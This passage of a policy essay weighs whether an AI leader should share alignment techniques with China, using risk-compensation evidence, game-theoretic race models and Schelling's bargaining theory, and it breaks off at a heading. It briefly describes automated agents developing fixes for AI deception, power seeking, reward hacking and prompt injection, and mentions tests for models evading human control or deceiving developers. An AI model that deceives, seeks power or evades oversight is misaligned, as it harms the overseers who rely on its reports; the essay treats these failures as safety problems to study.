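A paper count only measures activity, though, and many of these papers closely follow published Western work. They show that Chinese researchers can use what the leader publishes, but not that they could discover what it withholds. The best example of apparent independent discovery is a talk held alongside the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. The speaker described how to confine dangerous abilities to separate parts of a model, so that a developer could switch those parts off. AE Studio and Anthropic published a very similar idea, called GRAM, the same month. But GRAM builds on a public 2024 paper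 that the Chinese team could also have read, and Labenz found no written version of the Chinese work.

China may take longer to find a withheld alignment technique if its safety researchers lack money or its laboratories aren't looking for it. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem* estimates that Western donors give between $250 million and $600 million a year to AI safety, while independent safety work in China has almost no funding. The state-backed Shanghai AI Lab alone accounts for about one in ten papers in Concordia's database. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* adds that leading Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as a matter of complying with rules, and that several people its team met blamed American chip restrictions for leaving less computing power for safety tests.

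AI systems that do alignment research could greatly shorten the delay, and the experiment by Chen and colleagues gives some idea of how much. They targeted ten failures: sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief), jailbreaks, prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in material the model reads), power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations, reward hacking and concealing uncertainty.

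For each failure, four agents first surveyed the published research. Five more agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a training method, wrote a short paper describing it and submitted the code to an automated monitor. If the monitor approved it, the agent trained a small open-weight model for about 30 minutes on a single chip. A separate program scored the result, and the agents could see each other's scores and code before they tried again.

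The researchers scored each method by the share of the possible improvement it achieved. On a benchmark with a maximum score of 1, this share is (new score − old score) / (1 − old score), so a method that raised a model from 0.6 to 0.8 received a score of 0.5. They combined the results from the three to five benchmarks for each failure using a geometric mean, which is zero if the model fails to improve on any one of them. They also rejected methods that significantly reduced the model's performance in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

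For all ten failures, the top method also improved the model's score on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the failures. The agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average, at about $4 an hour per agent. However, the humans could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

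Another test bears more directly on secret recipes. Chen and colleagues gave an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, partway through its alignment training, to agents running on Claude Sonnet 5, a slightly weaker model. In about 60 hours, the agents found a set of some 2,400 training examples that brought its alignment score to 65%. The released model, with Anthropic's full training, scored 72%. The 65% may be too generous because the agents had optimised for the same kind of audit that produced these scores, and the audit covered only the ten failures. Still, on those failures, Anthropic's unpublished training produced a score only seven points higher than 60 hours of automated work did.

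A Chinese laboratory would need a capable model of its own to repeat this, and The Straits Times reports that Chinese start-ups made significant progress in catching up with American leaders in the summer of 2026. It would also need published research to build on. When Chen and colleagues removed the literature survey in a test on sycophancy, the agents closed 21% of the gap instead of 29%, although this was a single run. Of the methods proposed for sycophancy, 98% built on one published approach. Agents like these are good at combining and refining known ideas, so they might take much longer to rediscover a truly new idea the leader had kept secret.

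Chen and colleagues point out that automated researchers can't measure their progress on a new or rare failure without a benchmark for it. Some dangerous behaviour may appear only after an agent has worked for days, which makes experiments on it slow. The leader's most durable advantage is therefore probably a test for a failure that others have not yet learnt to detect. A rival might match a fix for sycophancy within weeks, but it could lack such a test until its own models failed in the same way and someone noticed.

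Diplomacy is slow by comparison. The United States and China held their first official meeting on AI in May 2024 and took 28 months to agree on an incident channel. If a rival had a 10% chance each month of finding a technique, it would have about a 5% chance of still needing it after 28 months. So a leader would do better to offer a share of its future findings than any single method it had when the talks began.

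## When sharing safety knowledge lowers total risk and when it raises it

Once a rival has a safety technique, it may deploy more AI systems, or deploy them sooner, because each one is safer. Enough extra systems will cancel the safety gain. This is an example of risk compensation, in which people respond to a safety measure by taking more risk. A leader could therefore have a reason to share the technique only if the rival agrees to limit deployment, even if the leader sought no advantage for itself.

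Suppose a rival runs 10 AI systems, each with a 2% chance of causing a serious accident in a year (all figures are invented). It can expect 0.2 accidents a year. A shared technique halves the chance to 1%, which would lower the expected number to 0.1 if the rival still ran 10 systems. But the rival's officials are so reassured that they deploy 30, and the expected number rises to 0.3. The break-even point is 20 systems, because doubling the number of systems cancels out halving the chance of an accident in each. If the rival had agreed to stop at 15, the expected number would have fallen to 0.15.

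This calculation assumes that every accident is equally bad, but a rival might also use the technique to deploy more powerful systems or give its systems more important jobs. If each accident then did twice the damage, the expected harm from 10 systems would be as high as it was before the technique arrived.

### How strongly people respond to safer technology

The economist Sam Peltzman made the classic argument for risk compensation in 1975, after American regulators had required seat belts and other protection in new cars. Drivers weigh the danger of a crash against the benefits of driving fast, such as a shorter journey. When a crash becomes less likely to kill them, some will drive faster. This puts pedestrians, whom the new equipment doesn't protect, in more danger. Peltzman concluded that this response had offset roughly all of the reduction in deaths that the rules should have produced.

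The psychologist Gerald Wilde later proposed that people have a target level of risk and adjust their behaviour until they return to it. If that were true of AI developers, no shared technique could reduce risk for long. *Alignment Backfire* (2026), a paper on the side effects of safety measures in language models, describes Peltzman's offset as only partial. It also cites a 2004 study that linked helmet rules in youth ice hockey to more aggressive play.

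The evidence that people fully offset safety measures by taking more risks is poor. Slate's *The insidious idea about “safety” that keeps putting us in danger* concludes that tests of risk compensation usually give ambiguous results or contradict the idea. In one of its examples, nearly every American state required motorcycle helmets in 1975, but many repealed those laws over the following years and motorcyclist deaths rose. That is hard to explain if riders had been cancelling out the protection by riding recklessly.

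AI developers may respond to safety improvements more strongly than drivers do. A company can run thousands of copies of a model at once, while a driver can use only one car at a time. Companies and defence ministries also deliberately decide whether a system is safe enough to use, so a better test result can directly change what they deploy.

How much more risk a rival takes after receiving a safety technique depends on how much the fear of accidents was holding it back. *Notes on risk compensation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that this effect was weak when the post was written, because safety concerns did little to limit AI systems, but could become strong once systems offer enormous benefits along with large risks. Leading Chinese companies rarely publish safety results, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that safety worries decide few of their releases. A technique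 for making ordinary chatbots safer would therefore probably not cause many extra releases in China. In contrast, the major military powers have held back from fielding fully autonomous weapons for fear of horrific mistakes, and a technique that made such weapons somewhat more reliable could remove that restraint.

### Safe enough to release, but still too dangerous

Partial fixes are the most worrying case. *Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023) describes a "dangerous valley" in which a system is safe enough for its developer to want to deploy it but still too dangerous for society. The valley exists because the developer keeps most of the profit and bears only part of the harm.

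Suppose a system would earn its developer $10 billion, and an accident would cost the developer $100 billion and the world $1 trillion in total (again, invented figures). The developer gains from releasing the system if the chance of an accident is below 10%. If the developer's profit is the only benefit, the world gains only if the chance is below 1%. At 15%, the developer doesn't release the system. If a shared technique reduces the chance to 5%, the developer releases it, at an expected cost to the world of $50 billion. A technique that reduced the chance to 0.5% would make the release worthwhile for both the developer and the world.

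A leader with only the weaker technique could wait until it has the better one, or share the weaker one now in return for a promise that the rival will not deploy its system yet. The promise would be hard to write, because nobody can measure the chance of an AI catastrophe precisely enough to tell 5% from 0.5%. In practice, the two sides would have to agree on tests that the system must pass before it is deployed.

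*AI Safety* (2024) makes a more pessimistic argument, using the example of a rock climber who is doomed to fall. Chalk helps her climb higher, so she falls further. Similarly, a safety measure that postpones the first serious AI failure might cause it to happen in a more powerful system and do more damage. This holds only if the failure is coming anyway and nobody uses the extra time to prevent it. A cap on how powerful the rival's systems may become would address the problem directly, because it would limit the damage from a later failure while still letting the rival use the safety measure.

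### What the formal models conclude

In the preliminary working paper *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) used game theory to study when a safety improvement makes a technology race more dangerous. In their model, two states compete to be first to use a risky technology successfully. Each starts with limited knowledge and has some chance of learning more in every period. Knowledge has three levels, and a state at the top level can use the technology without danger.

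Until then, a state can wait or use the most powerful version it knows how to build. A state at the middle level can also choose a weaker version that it understands better, which is less likely to cause a disaster but also less likely to win. The winner's payoff is 0, the loser's is −e, and both get −1 if either causes a disaster. Here e is enmity, or how much each state minds losing to the other. It lies between 0 and 1, so both would rather lose than suffer a disaster.

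In one of their examples, enmity is low (0.3) and one state is ahead. If using the most powerful version carries more than about a 20% risk of disaster per attempt, both states wait, then use the weaker version if the trailing state catches up. If the risk is below about 17%, both use the most powerful version they have at every stage. Solving the model with the same settings shows that an improvement that cuts the risk per attempt from 21% to 16% raises the chance that the race ends in disaster from about 4% to about 17%. Further improvements lower the total again, because both states are already using the most powerful version they have. But even at 5% per attempt, the lowest value the example allows, the total is about 5%, still slightly higher than it was at 21% per attempt.

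States with more enmity are willing to use dangerous versions of a technology even without a safety improvement, so making those versions safer is more likely to reduce total risk. *Safety Not Guaranteed* limits its warning about weakened or reversed safety gains to cases where competitors are not already deploying the riskiest technologies. A leader should therefore worry more about giving a partial fix to a cautious rival than to a reckless one, which complicates using safety knowledge to reward caution.

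The percentages show what can happen, not what is likely between the United States and China. The model assumes each state can see how much the other knows. It also gives both states the same risk for each choice, so a safety improvement reaches them both at once. A leader that shared a technique it already used would change only its rival's risk, so the overall result could differ. Stafford and colleagues don't oppose sharing in general, but they suggest that researchers sometimes wait to share a technique until it reduces the danger substantially, or work on making a less powerful version of the technology safer so that states choose it instead.

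Sharing a technique may also help the trailing rival catch up, which can raise or lower the risk. In the model, a trailing rival that is capable and badly wants to win gambles on technology it doesn't understand. If it catches up, it becomes more careful, because it can compete with a version it understands better. A rival that is less capable or less eager to win doesn't use the technology while it is behind, so helping it catch up increases the danger.

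An experiment supports the idea that being behind makes people reckless. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe development brought faster progress and more immediate reward, but it built up a risk, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. Participants chose unsafe development more often when they were falling behind or their opponent had just chosen it, and less often when they were ahead. The risk fell only on the person who took it, so the experiment is weak evidence of how people behave when a disaster would harm both sides.

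Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, asked what happens when rivals learn how close they are. This matters for reciprocal disclosure because test results and safety findings can reveal how advanced a developer's models are. In their model, each state has a research capability x and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows the state down, so its performance is x − s. A state whose performance exceeds its rival's by d wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−md)), where e is now the mathematical constant, about 2.718. A larger m makes a small lead more decisive. With a lead of 0.5, the better performer wins about 73% of the time if m is 2 and more than 99% of the time if m is 10. The winner then uses the technology and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

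More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting safety a little greatly improves a state's chance of winning. States that learn they are far apart in capability compete less, while states that learn they are close cut corners on safety. In the main example, it is safer for states to know each other's capabilities when m, the decisiveness of the race, is below about 6, and safer for them not to know when it is higher.

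The space race shows how information can speed up a close contest. The United States had given its satellite programme a low priority, but after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, it hurried to launch its own satellite four months later. Secrecy has dangers too. It let Soviet leaders exaggerate their missile production in the same period, and the United States built up its arsenal to close a Soviet lead that did not exist. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4.

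American and Chinese AI developers are close in capability, so disclosure could make them more reckless if both believed a few months' lead would decide the race. Exchanging accident reports would probably be safer than exchanging results that show whose model is stronger.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also considered races in which the loser can cause a disaster too. This fits AI better, since both countries' companies already deploy their systems. The more the loser affects the total risk, the less both sides invest in safety, because each benefits less from its own precautions. A leader therefore has reason to care about its rival's safety even if it expects to win. But the model doesn't cover what happens when one state gives the other a safety technique. It assumes that every gain in safety reduces performance by the same amount, whereas an alignment advance can make that reduction smaller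 or even improve performance.

### Safety techniques that also make AI more powerful

Capability spillover gives the leader another reason to hesitate before sharing safety knowledge. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) gives three examples. Reinforcement learning from human feedback can train a model to follow Chinese Communist Party ideology as easily as American values. Developers can use a test of how well a model helps with cyberattacks to train a model to help more effectively. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model works internally, has in a few cases inspired more efficient model designs, which are especially useful to Chinese developers who can't buy the best chips.

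RAND compares safety techniques to seatbelts and brakes that could help Chinese organisations "drive faster and more dangerously". The same worry led American officials to withhold locks for its nuclear weapons from Pakistan. More reliable AI is more likely to be used in weapons and other critical systems, where it could make China a stronger military competitor, or cause a crisis if it was still not reliable enough.

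*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), which developed alignment techniques, also warned that efficient techniques could be used to train systems for censorship or oppression. Limiting the number of systems would not solve this, because a government could do great harm with one system that reliably obeyed it.

Spillover varies a lot between techniques, even those with the same purpose. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) gives the example of truthfulness. A developer can make a model more truthful by teaching it more facts, which also makes it more capable, or by training it to be honest about what it believes and how sure it is, which is closer to a pure safety gain. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) adds that better ways to detect dangerous behaviour hidden inside a model do not make it better at tasks such as writing code. A test for deception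 should therefore have less spillover than most training methods.

Sheehan thinks the United States would probably want even its adversaries to adopt a technique that made a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable. This rule of thumb accounts for spillover but not risk compensation. If "25% safer" means that the chance of failure falls by a quarter, the rival would cancel the gain by increasing deployment by only a third. The rule works best for systems that the rival would deploy in the same numbers anyway.

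### Which areas suit rivals

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) compares the risks of cooperating on research into verification, protocols, infrastructure and evaluations. It considers whether cooperation would advance AI capabilities worldwide, help the rival more than the leader, expose sensitive information, or give the rival an opportunity to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software. It concludes that rivals could cooperate more easily on verification and protocols than on the other two areas.

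Verification means checking a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power a company used to train it. A method for checking this doesn't improve the model, but inspectors could learn about a data centre's security, and a rival that helped build the method could leave itself a secret way to cheat. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing verification tools in the open and paying people to find flaws.

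Protocols are agreed procedures, such as a common definition of an AI incident or a rule for what a developer should do when a model crosses a danger threshold. They mostly record what both sides already know, so agreeing on them reveals little. Countries can still try to shape standards to favour their own companies.

Shared infrastructure is riskier because computers bought for safety experiments can also train a dangerous model. Software for running tests is less risky. The British government's safety institute has already built one such platform, called Inspect.

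Evaluations vary most in how risky they are to share. To find out how dangerous a model could be, testers look for ways to get the best possible performance out of it, and developers can use the same methods to improve ordinary models. For example, asking a model to "think step by step" began as a simple way to get better answers, and some developers now build that instruction into their systems. A test for false or biased statements reveals much less about how to improve a model. Sheehan thinks that sharing approaches to testing for dangerous abilities, such as discovering new pathogens or evading human control, could be one of the most valuable results of US-China talks. But tests for these two abilities carry different risks, since the questions in a pathogen test could help someone who wanted to make a weapon.

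Bucknall and colleagues did not compare the benefits of cooperating in these areas, and an area that is safe for cooperation may do little to make AI safer. A shared definition of an incident, for example, won't stop a model from deceiving its developers. But a leader that wanted to trade a riskier technique for a rival's restraint would need verification tools to check that the rival was keeping its promise, so it has a good reason to share those tools first.

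### If the rival will find it anyway

A common reply to these worries is that Chinese researchers are skilled and will eventually discover most of the same techniques themselves. RAND accepts that this is partly true but argues that a lead of even a few months could matter, especially if AI progress speeds up.

The reply weakens the case for withholding a technique, but it also means that withholding does less harm. In the earlier example, if sharing the technique would raise expected accidents from 0.2 to 0.3 a year, withholding it for six months prevents 0.05 accidents. If the rival would deploy only 15 systems, sharing would lower expected accidents to 0.15 a year, and the same delay causes 0.025 extra accidents. A shorter delay makes both effects smaller. Automated research may have cut the delay to weeks for techniques that fix some well-understood failures, and a leader has little to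 gain by withholding those until the rival agrees to restraint. It has more reason to wait for an agreement if the rival is about to make an important decision, such as whether to put AI in charge of a weapon.

### What to share freely and what to tie to restraint

A leader should freely share tests that reveal when a model misbehaves, as long as the tests don't also teach dangerous skills. A failed test gives the rival a reason to hold a system back, but a weak test can give false reassurance, so the leader should explain what the test misses. The leader should also freely share verification tools, incident definitions and accident reports. It should share a fix just as freely if the rival already uses the systems the fix would make safer and is unlikely to use many more of them as a result. The case for sharing such a fix is stronger if the rival is already reckless.

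When a fix is only partial and fear of accidents is the main thing stopping the rival from deploying a dangerous system, the leader should share the fix only in exchange for the rival's restraint. The same applies to a training method that would make the rival's models much more powerful as well as safer. The leader should not share methods that bring out a model's most dangerous abilities, because even the rival's restraint is probably not enough to justify it.

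The restraint also has to limit the danger that the technique creates. A cap on training compute can slow the development of more powerful models, but it doesn't stop a company from running thousands of copies of a model it has already trained. If the technique makes military AI more reliable, the rival should agree to keep that AI away from weapons until it passes tests both sides accept. Inspections help if they check that promise, but a rival that only opens its laboratories can still deploy as many systems as it likes.

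## Whether a threat to withhold is believable

A threat to withhold an alignment technique is believable only if the leader would still want to withhold it after the rival refuses the leader's terms. Because the two sides share the risk, the leader may prefer to hand the technique over anyway, and a rival that expects this has no reason to accept the terms. The more a technique reduces the shared risk, the more the leader wants the rival to have it, and the less believable the threat is.

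In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that states should share solutions to the alignment problem out of self-interest, even with competitors, because no state benefits if a rival loses control of superintelligence. As a precedent, they cite the United States giving the Soviet Union information during the Cold War about locks that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. They expect that if one state found and shared a solution, other states would probably adopt it. They add that sharing would signal a wish to cooperate and avoid a race.

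If Rendall and colleagues are right, a leader that fully solved alignment could not use the solution as leverage. But their argument assumes that sharing hurts the leader little compared with the danger it removes, and some governments may disagree. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative were falling behind a rival. Such officials would also see a rival's obedient superintelligence as a disaster, and sharing an alignment technique would help the rival build one, so they could credibly threaten to withhold even a full solution. Today's techniques are only partial fixes, so a leader has less self-interested reason to share them.

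### A worked example

An example with invented figures illustrates when the threat works. Suppose each side would lose 100 in an AI catastrophe. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if the rival lacks the technique, 6% if the rival has it, and 3% if the rival also accepts restraint. The rival loses 5 by accepting restraint, for instance in lost business. The leader loses c by sharing, because the technique also makes the rival a stronger competitor.

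| Outcome | Chance of catastrophe | Leader's gain | Rival's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader withholds | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| Leader shares, rival accepts no restraint | 6% | 4 − c | 4 |
| Leader shares, rival accepts restraint | 3% | 7 − c | 7 − 5 = 2 |

If c is 2, the leader's threat to withhold isn't believable. After a refusal, sharing reduces the leader's expected loss by 4, which outweighs the 2 it gives up by sharing, so it shares anyway. The rival can foresee this. It gains 4 by refusing and waiting, but only 2 by accepting restraint, so it refuses.

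If c is 5, the leader would lose 1 by sharing without restraint, so it really would withhold. The rival now chooses between a gain of 2 and nothing, so it accepts. The leader gains 7 and gives up 5.

The cost of sharing must therefore be between 4 and 7. Below 4, the leader shares whatever the rival does, and above 7, it doesn't want the deal even if the rival shows restraint. The leader gains 2 in both of the cases above, but the chance of catastrophe is 6% when the cost of sharing is low and 3% when it is high.

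The leader needs a threat, and can use one, only when restraint would require the rival to give up something it values at between 3 and 7. Once the rival has the technique, restraint reduces its own expected loss by 3, so it would restrain itself without being asked if it had to give up less than that. If it had to give up more than 7, it would refuse the deal even if it believed the threat.

The bargain works over a narrower range of conditions when the technique is more effective. If the technique alone reduced the chance to 4%, the leader's loss from sharing would have to be between 6 and 7. If it reduced the chance only to 7%, the loss could be anywhere between 3 and 7. The leader therefore has more leverage with a technique that does less by itself, but only up to a point. If the technique alone left the chance at 9%, the rival would gain 6 from restraint and lose 5, so it would restrain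 itself without being asked. Risk compensation also makes withholding more credible, because the leader gains less safety from sharing if the rival would respond by deploying more systems.

A threat to withhold is believable only if the leader would be better off withholding than sharing. It is not enough that withholding would hurt the rival more than the leader. When c is 2, the rival loses 4 from withholding and the leader loses only 2, yet the leader still won't withhold. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, a set of lecture notes, also rejects the common claim that a credible threat must hurt the opponent more than the party carrying it out.

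This affects which alignment advances a leader could trade. A test for deception usually has little capability spillover, so the leader would lose little by sharing it and would struggle to make a threat to withhold it believable. The leader would lose more by sharing a training method that makes models much more useful as well as safer. A government could credibly threaten to withhold such a method, but the rival might suspect that it was withholding the method for commercial reasons and that it would never hand over the whole thing.

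### How worried each side is

The threat also depends on how dangerous the two sides think AI is. Suppose that sharing costs the leader 5, restraint costs the rival 5, and the technique and restraint reduce the chance of catastrophe in the same proportions as before. Only the starting chance changes, and both sides agree on it:

- Below about 7%, there is no deal, because the technique and restraint together are worth less than 5 to each side.
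- Between about 7% and 12.5%, the leader can credibly withhold, and the rival accepts restraint.
- Between 12.5% and about 17%, the leader is too frightened to withhold, so the rival gets the technique without accepting restraint.
- Above about 17%, the leader shares and the rival restrains itself out of fear.

Nobody can estimate the real chance precisely enough to know which of these applies. Rendall and colleagues quote the researcher Rose Hadshar, who concluded in 2023 that it was hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none. The example still shows that a frightening accident makes the rival want a fix more but also makes the leader more eager to provide one. A moderate scare could destroy the leader's leverage without persuading the rival to slow down.

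The bargain works best when the rival is more worried about superintelligence than the leader is, but the side that knows more about alignment may well be the more worried one. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers with no experience of superintelligence to dismiss it as science fiction, and a rival that does so won't trade restraint or transparency for protection from it. They also write that the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned. If officials in Beijing believe that, they have more reason to take seriously an American threat to withhold alignment advances.

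A leader could also bluff. The rival can't observe c, the amount the leader would lose by sharing, so a leader whose c is 2 could claim that it is 5. If the rival refuses, it gains 4 if the leader is bluffing and nothing if it isn't. If it accepts, it gains 2 either way. The rival should therefore accept only if it thinks the leader is at least 50% likely to be telling the truth. American laboratories make bluffing harder when they publish safety research freely, because this suggests that they don't lose much by sharing.

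### Threatening delay instead of refusal

A leader that can't credibly refuse forever might threaten to delay instead. This seems more believable, since governments are slow even when they want to act. But a short delay may not hurt the rival enough.

Suppose the risk in the example is spread evenly over 24 months and the leader loses 2 by sharing. If the leader shares after six months, the rival still gets three-quarters of the benefit, or 3, which is more than the 2 it would get by accepting restraint. The rival prefers the deal only if the threatened delay is longer than a year. The leader would be exposed to the risk during that year too, and after any refusal it would do better to share at once.

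If the leader would still lose 2 by sharing after holding out for a year, it would have no reason left to give in, because sharing would then prevent only 2 of expected loss. But it would first have to hold out for that whole year, when sharing would have left it better off.

A threat to delay is most believable when carrying it out requires no decision. If an export licence normally takes a year, the leader can cause a delay by doing nothing, though officials can usually speed up a licence in an emergency. If the rival needs a fix for a well-understood failure, it may also be able to ignore the threat and do the work itself, since automated researchers at Anthropic developed some fixes of this kind within days.

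### Laws that tie the leader's hands

In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1956) described how a negotiator can gain by giving up the freedom to concede. He wrote that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". In one of his examples, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and the seller knows this and has no reason to accept less. The buyer then makes an enforceable bet with someone else that he won't pay more than $16,000, and he forfeits $5,000 if he does. Paying $17,000 would now cost him $22,000, more than the house is worth to him. If the seller can see the bet and would rather have $16,000 than no sale, the buyer gets the house for $16,000.

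Legislation can do the same for a government. Schelling points out that American negotiators have a firmer position when the law limits what they can offer and Congress clearly won't meet in time to change it. Congress could forbid the transfer of certain alignment techniques to China unless China accepted a compute limit. American officials could then truthfully tell Beijing that the law barred them from giving these techniques away.

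Such a law would have to be hard to change. Many laws on foreign policy let the president waive a restriction in the national interest, and a waiver would bring the original problem back. Even without a waiver, Congress could repeal the law when the danger grew, so Chinese officials could refuse the trade and wait for frightened Americans to lobby Congress to repeal it. Schelling saw a similar weakness in the bet on the house, because the seller could offer the third party a modest sum to cancel it. The law also couldn't keep a technique from China if somebody had already published it.

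A law that did bind the leader could backfire. If the rival would lose 8 from restraint, rather than the 5 the leader assumed, the rival will refuse. Both sides would then face the full 10% chance of catastrophe, even though the leader would have preferred to share.

In the example, if the leader's direct loss from sharing is 2, it still gains 2 overall by sharing without conditions. If it binds itself first, it gains 5 when the rival accepts and nothing when the rival refuses. So binding itself is better for the leader on average if the rival has more than a 40% chance of accepting. But the average chance of catastrophe is lower than the 6% under unconditional sharing only if the rival has more than about a 57% chance of accepting. Between 40% and 57%, binding itself is better for the leader but makes a catastrophe more likely.

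A government can also try to commit itself by publicly promising to withhold an advance. Negotiators sometimes stir up public opinion so that any concession would look like appeasement. Schelling notes that this requires the public to see both the original position and the outcome. But a government could secretly hand over a training method without outsiders knowing it had broken its promise, so the rival's officials might expect a private concession whatever the government says publicly. Public pressure could also reverse after an accident, when voters might demand that the government share whatever could prevent another.

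A government might instead leave the decision to the company that owns the technique. In Schelling's example, a car insurer can threaten to go to court more convincingly than a driver can, because it has a reputation to protect in later cases. An AI company would bear most of the commercial cost of sharing but only a small part of the damage from a catastrophe, so its refusal would be easy to believe. But if the government badly wanted the rival to have the technique, it could pay the company to release it, and the rival would know this.

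The rival can also bind itself. If China's leaders publicly vowed never to accept a compute limit in exchange for safety help, giving in later would be embarrassing. Schelling describes two bargainers who commit themselves by letter before either hears from the other. Each is then stuck with a position the other can't accept, and there is no sale. If two governments did this with a safety technique, both would remain in danger. An American law meant as leverage should therefore at least wait until diplomats know that Beijing has not made such a vow.

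### Building a reputation over many techniques

The leader has more reason to stand firm if it expects to offer other techniques later. Schelling thinks the advantage goes to the side that can point to many other negotiations where a concession now would hurt it. An American government might say that if it gave China one technique for nothing, China would expect the next one for nothing too.

Suppose that new techniques appear regularly, each with the same figures as before, and that the harm to the leader from sharing each one is 2. If the leader withholds a technique after a refusal, it forgoes the 2 it could have gained by sharing. If this persuades the rival to accept later offers, the leader gains 5 from each of them instead of 2. Withholding once is therefore worthwhile if it has more than a two-in-three chance of securing at least one later deal.

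The rival can also hold out now to get better terms later. It loses 2 each time it refuses a deal and the leader withholds the technique, but it gains an extra 2 each time it later gets a technique without accepting restraint. Refusing once is therefore worthwhile if the rival expects it to win more than one later technique without restraint. The leader has a slightly stronger reason to stand firm in this example, but both face the 10% chance of catastrophe while the rival refuses and the leader withholds.

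The leader's reputation for withholding also becomes less useful when few deals remain. If both sides know which technique will be the last, the leader has no later deal to protect and will share it even if the rival concedes nothing. Withholding the technique before it therefore won't make the final threat believable, so the leader has no reason to withhold that one either. The same reasoning applies all the way back to the first technique. In practice, governments don't know which technique will be the last. But a government that expects superintelligence within two years expects few more deals, and the last techniques may be the ones it is most afraid to withhold.

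Dividing the threat into small steps makes it easier to believe. Suppose the leader splits a technique into eight tranches. Each side gains 0.5 from every tranche shared, but the leader also loses 0.25 by sharing it. If the rival breaks its promise, the leader gives up a net gain of only 0.25 by holding back the next tranche, a small loss for showing that it will withhold again. The rival can also give up its freedom in steps, so neither side has to trust the other with everything at once.

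Some techniques don't divide well, though. Half of a training recipe may be useless, or it may fix just enough to make a dangerous system look ready for release. The last instalment also raises the same problem as the last technique, because the leader has no later instalments to protect. Instalments work better for a continuing supply of tests and updates than for a single discovery that a rival can quickly understand and copy.

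Leaving the outcome partly to chance can make a threat believable when neither side would deliberately carry it out. Schelling (1980) discusses such threats in *The Strategy of Conflict*. A president might submit the transfer of a technique to a vote in Congress that could go either way. In the example, the rival would prefer to accept restraint only if Congress had more than a 50% chance of blocking the transfer. That is a large risk to create on purpose, and if the rival refused, the president would have every reason to lobby for approval.

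### What the rival can threaten in return

A trailing rival has leverage because its carelessness endangers the leader. Schelling imagines a man who knocks at a door and says he will stab himself on the porch unless he gets $10. He is more likely to get the money if his eyes are bloodshot, because he looks capable of doing it. Schelling also notes that a government too weak to collect taxes or defend itself may receive help that a more capable one would not. Similarly, a country that can't control its AI laboratories might receive safety knowledge without giving anything in return.

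Suppose the leader loses 5 by sharing the technique, so it can credibly threaten to withhold it from a careful rival. The rival then becomes more reckless, which raises the chance of catastrophe to 15% without the technique, 9% with it, and 4.5% with both the technique and restraint. Even if the rival shows no restraint, sharing now lowers the chance of catastrophe by 6 percentage points. That is worth 6 to the leader, more than the 5 it loses, so its threat is no longer credible.

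Recklessness is dangerous for the rival too, but the rival has less to lose by being reckless if it expects help. Without help, becoming reckless would raise its expected loss from 10 to 15. With help available, a careful rival accepts the deal and loses 8, with 3 from the remaining risk and 5 from restraint. A reckless rival gets the technique without restraint and loses 9. Recklessness then adds only 1 to the rival's expected loss instead of 5, so even a small gain in development speed could make recklessness worthwhile.

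The rival can also ask for money, chips or trade concessions in return for restraint. Once the careful rival in the example has the technique, it gives up 5 by showing restraint but reduces its expected loss by 3, so it would need a payment of at least 2. The leader would be willing to pay up to 3, because restraint also reduces the leader's expected loss by 3. A payment of 2.5 would therefore leave both better off without any threat to withhold. But if the rival is reckless, restraint is worth 4.5 to the leader, so the rival can hold out for a higher payment.

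The leader may not know the smallest offer the rival would accept. In Benson and Wen's (2011) *A Bargaining Model of Nuclear Weapons Development and Disarmament*, a government decides whether to compensate another for giving up its nuclear programme or force it to disarm. Only the government with the programme knows whether it badly wants nuclear weapons or would gain little from them. Likewise, a rival that would happily accept a compute limit could pretend that the limit would hurt it badly. Chinese laboratories publish few safety results, so American officials would also have trouble telling whether a laboratory is reckless or just secretive.

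The rival's threats have to be believable too. The rival might threaten to reject a safety technique unless the leader paid it to accept. But if the technique would save the rival 4 and had no drawbacks, the rival would use it without being paid. The threat becomes believable if the technique slows down the rival's products or if the people running the rival don't believe in the danger.

A rival that expects help also has less reason to invest in safety work of its own. Suppose it could develop the technique for 3 and save 4, a net gain of 1. If it thinks the leader is more than 25% likely to provide the technique without asking for anything in return, it does better on average by waiting. If the leader then withholds the technique, both sides face a danger that the rival would otherwise have reduced.

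A credible threat to withhold can therefore improve safety even without a deal, because it can push the rival to do its own research. But the leader can then lose the restraint it wanted. If the rival could develop the technique for 1.5, it would gain 2.5, more than the 2 it would get from accepting the leader's terms. The leader can't demand restraint that would burden the rival more than the money, time and risk of finding the technique alone.

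Gruetzemacher and colleagues found signs of this kind of behaviour in their tabletop games about an AI race. Companies often stressed safety to governments but gave it low priority internally. Deception was common even when players agreed to slow down and focus on safety. The people who ran the games also came to think that laboratories and states were unlikely to contribute equally to safety. Players don't bear the consequences of an accident, so real governments may be more careful, but they would have the same temptation to let somebody else pay for the research.

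### Refusing help before and after a rival is armed

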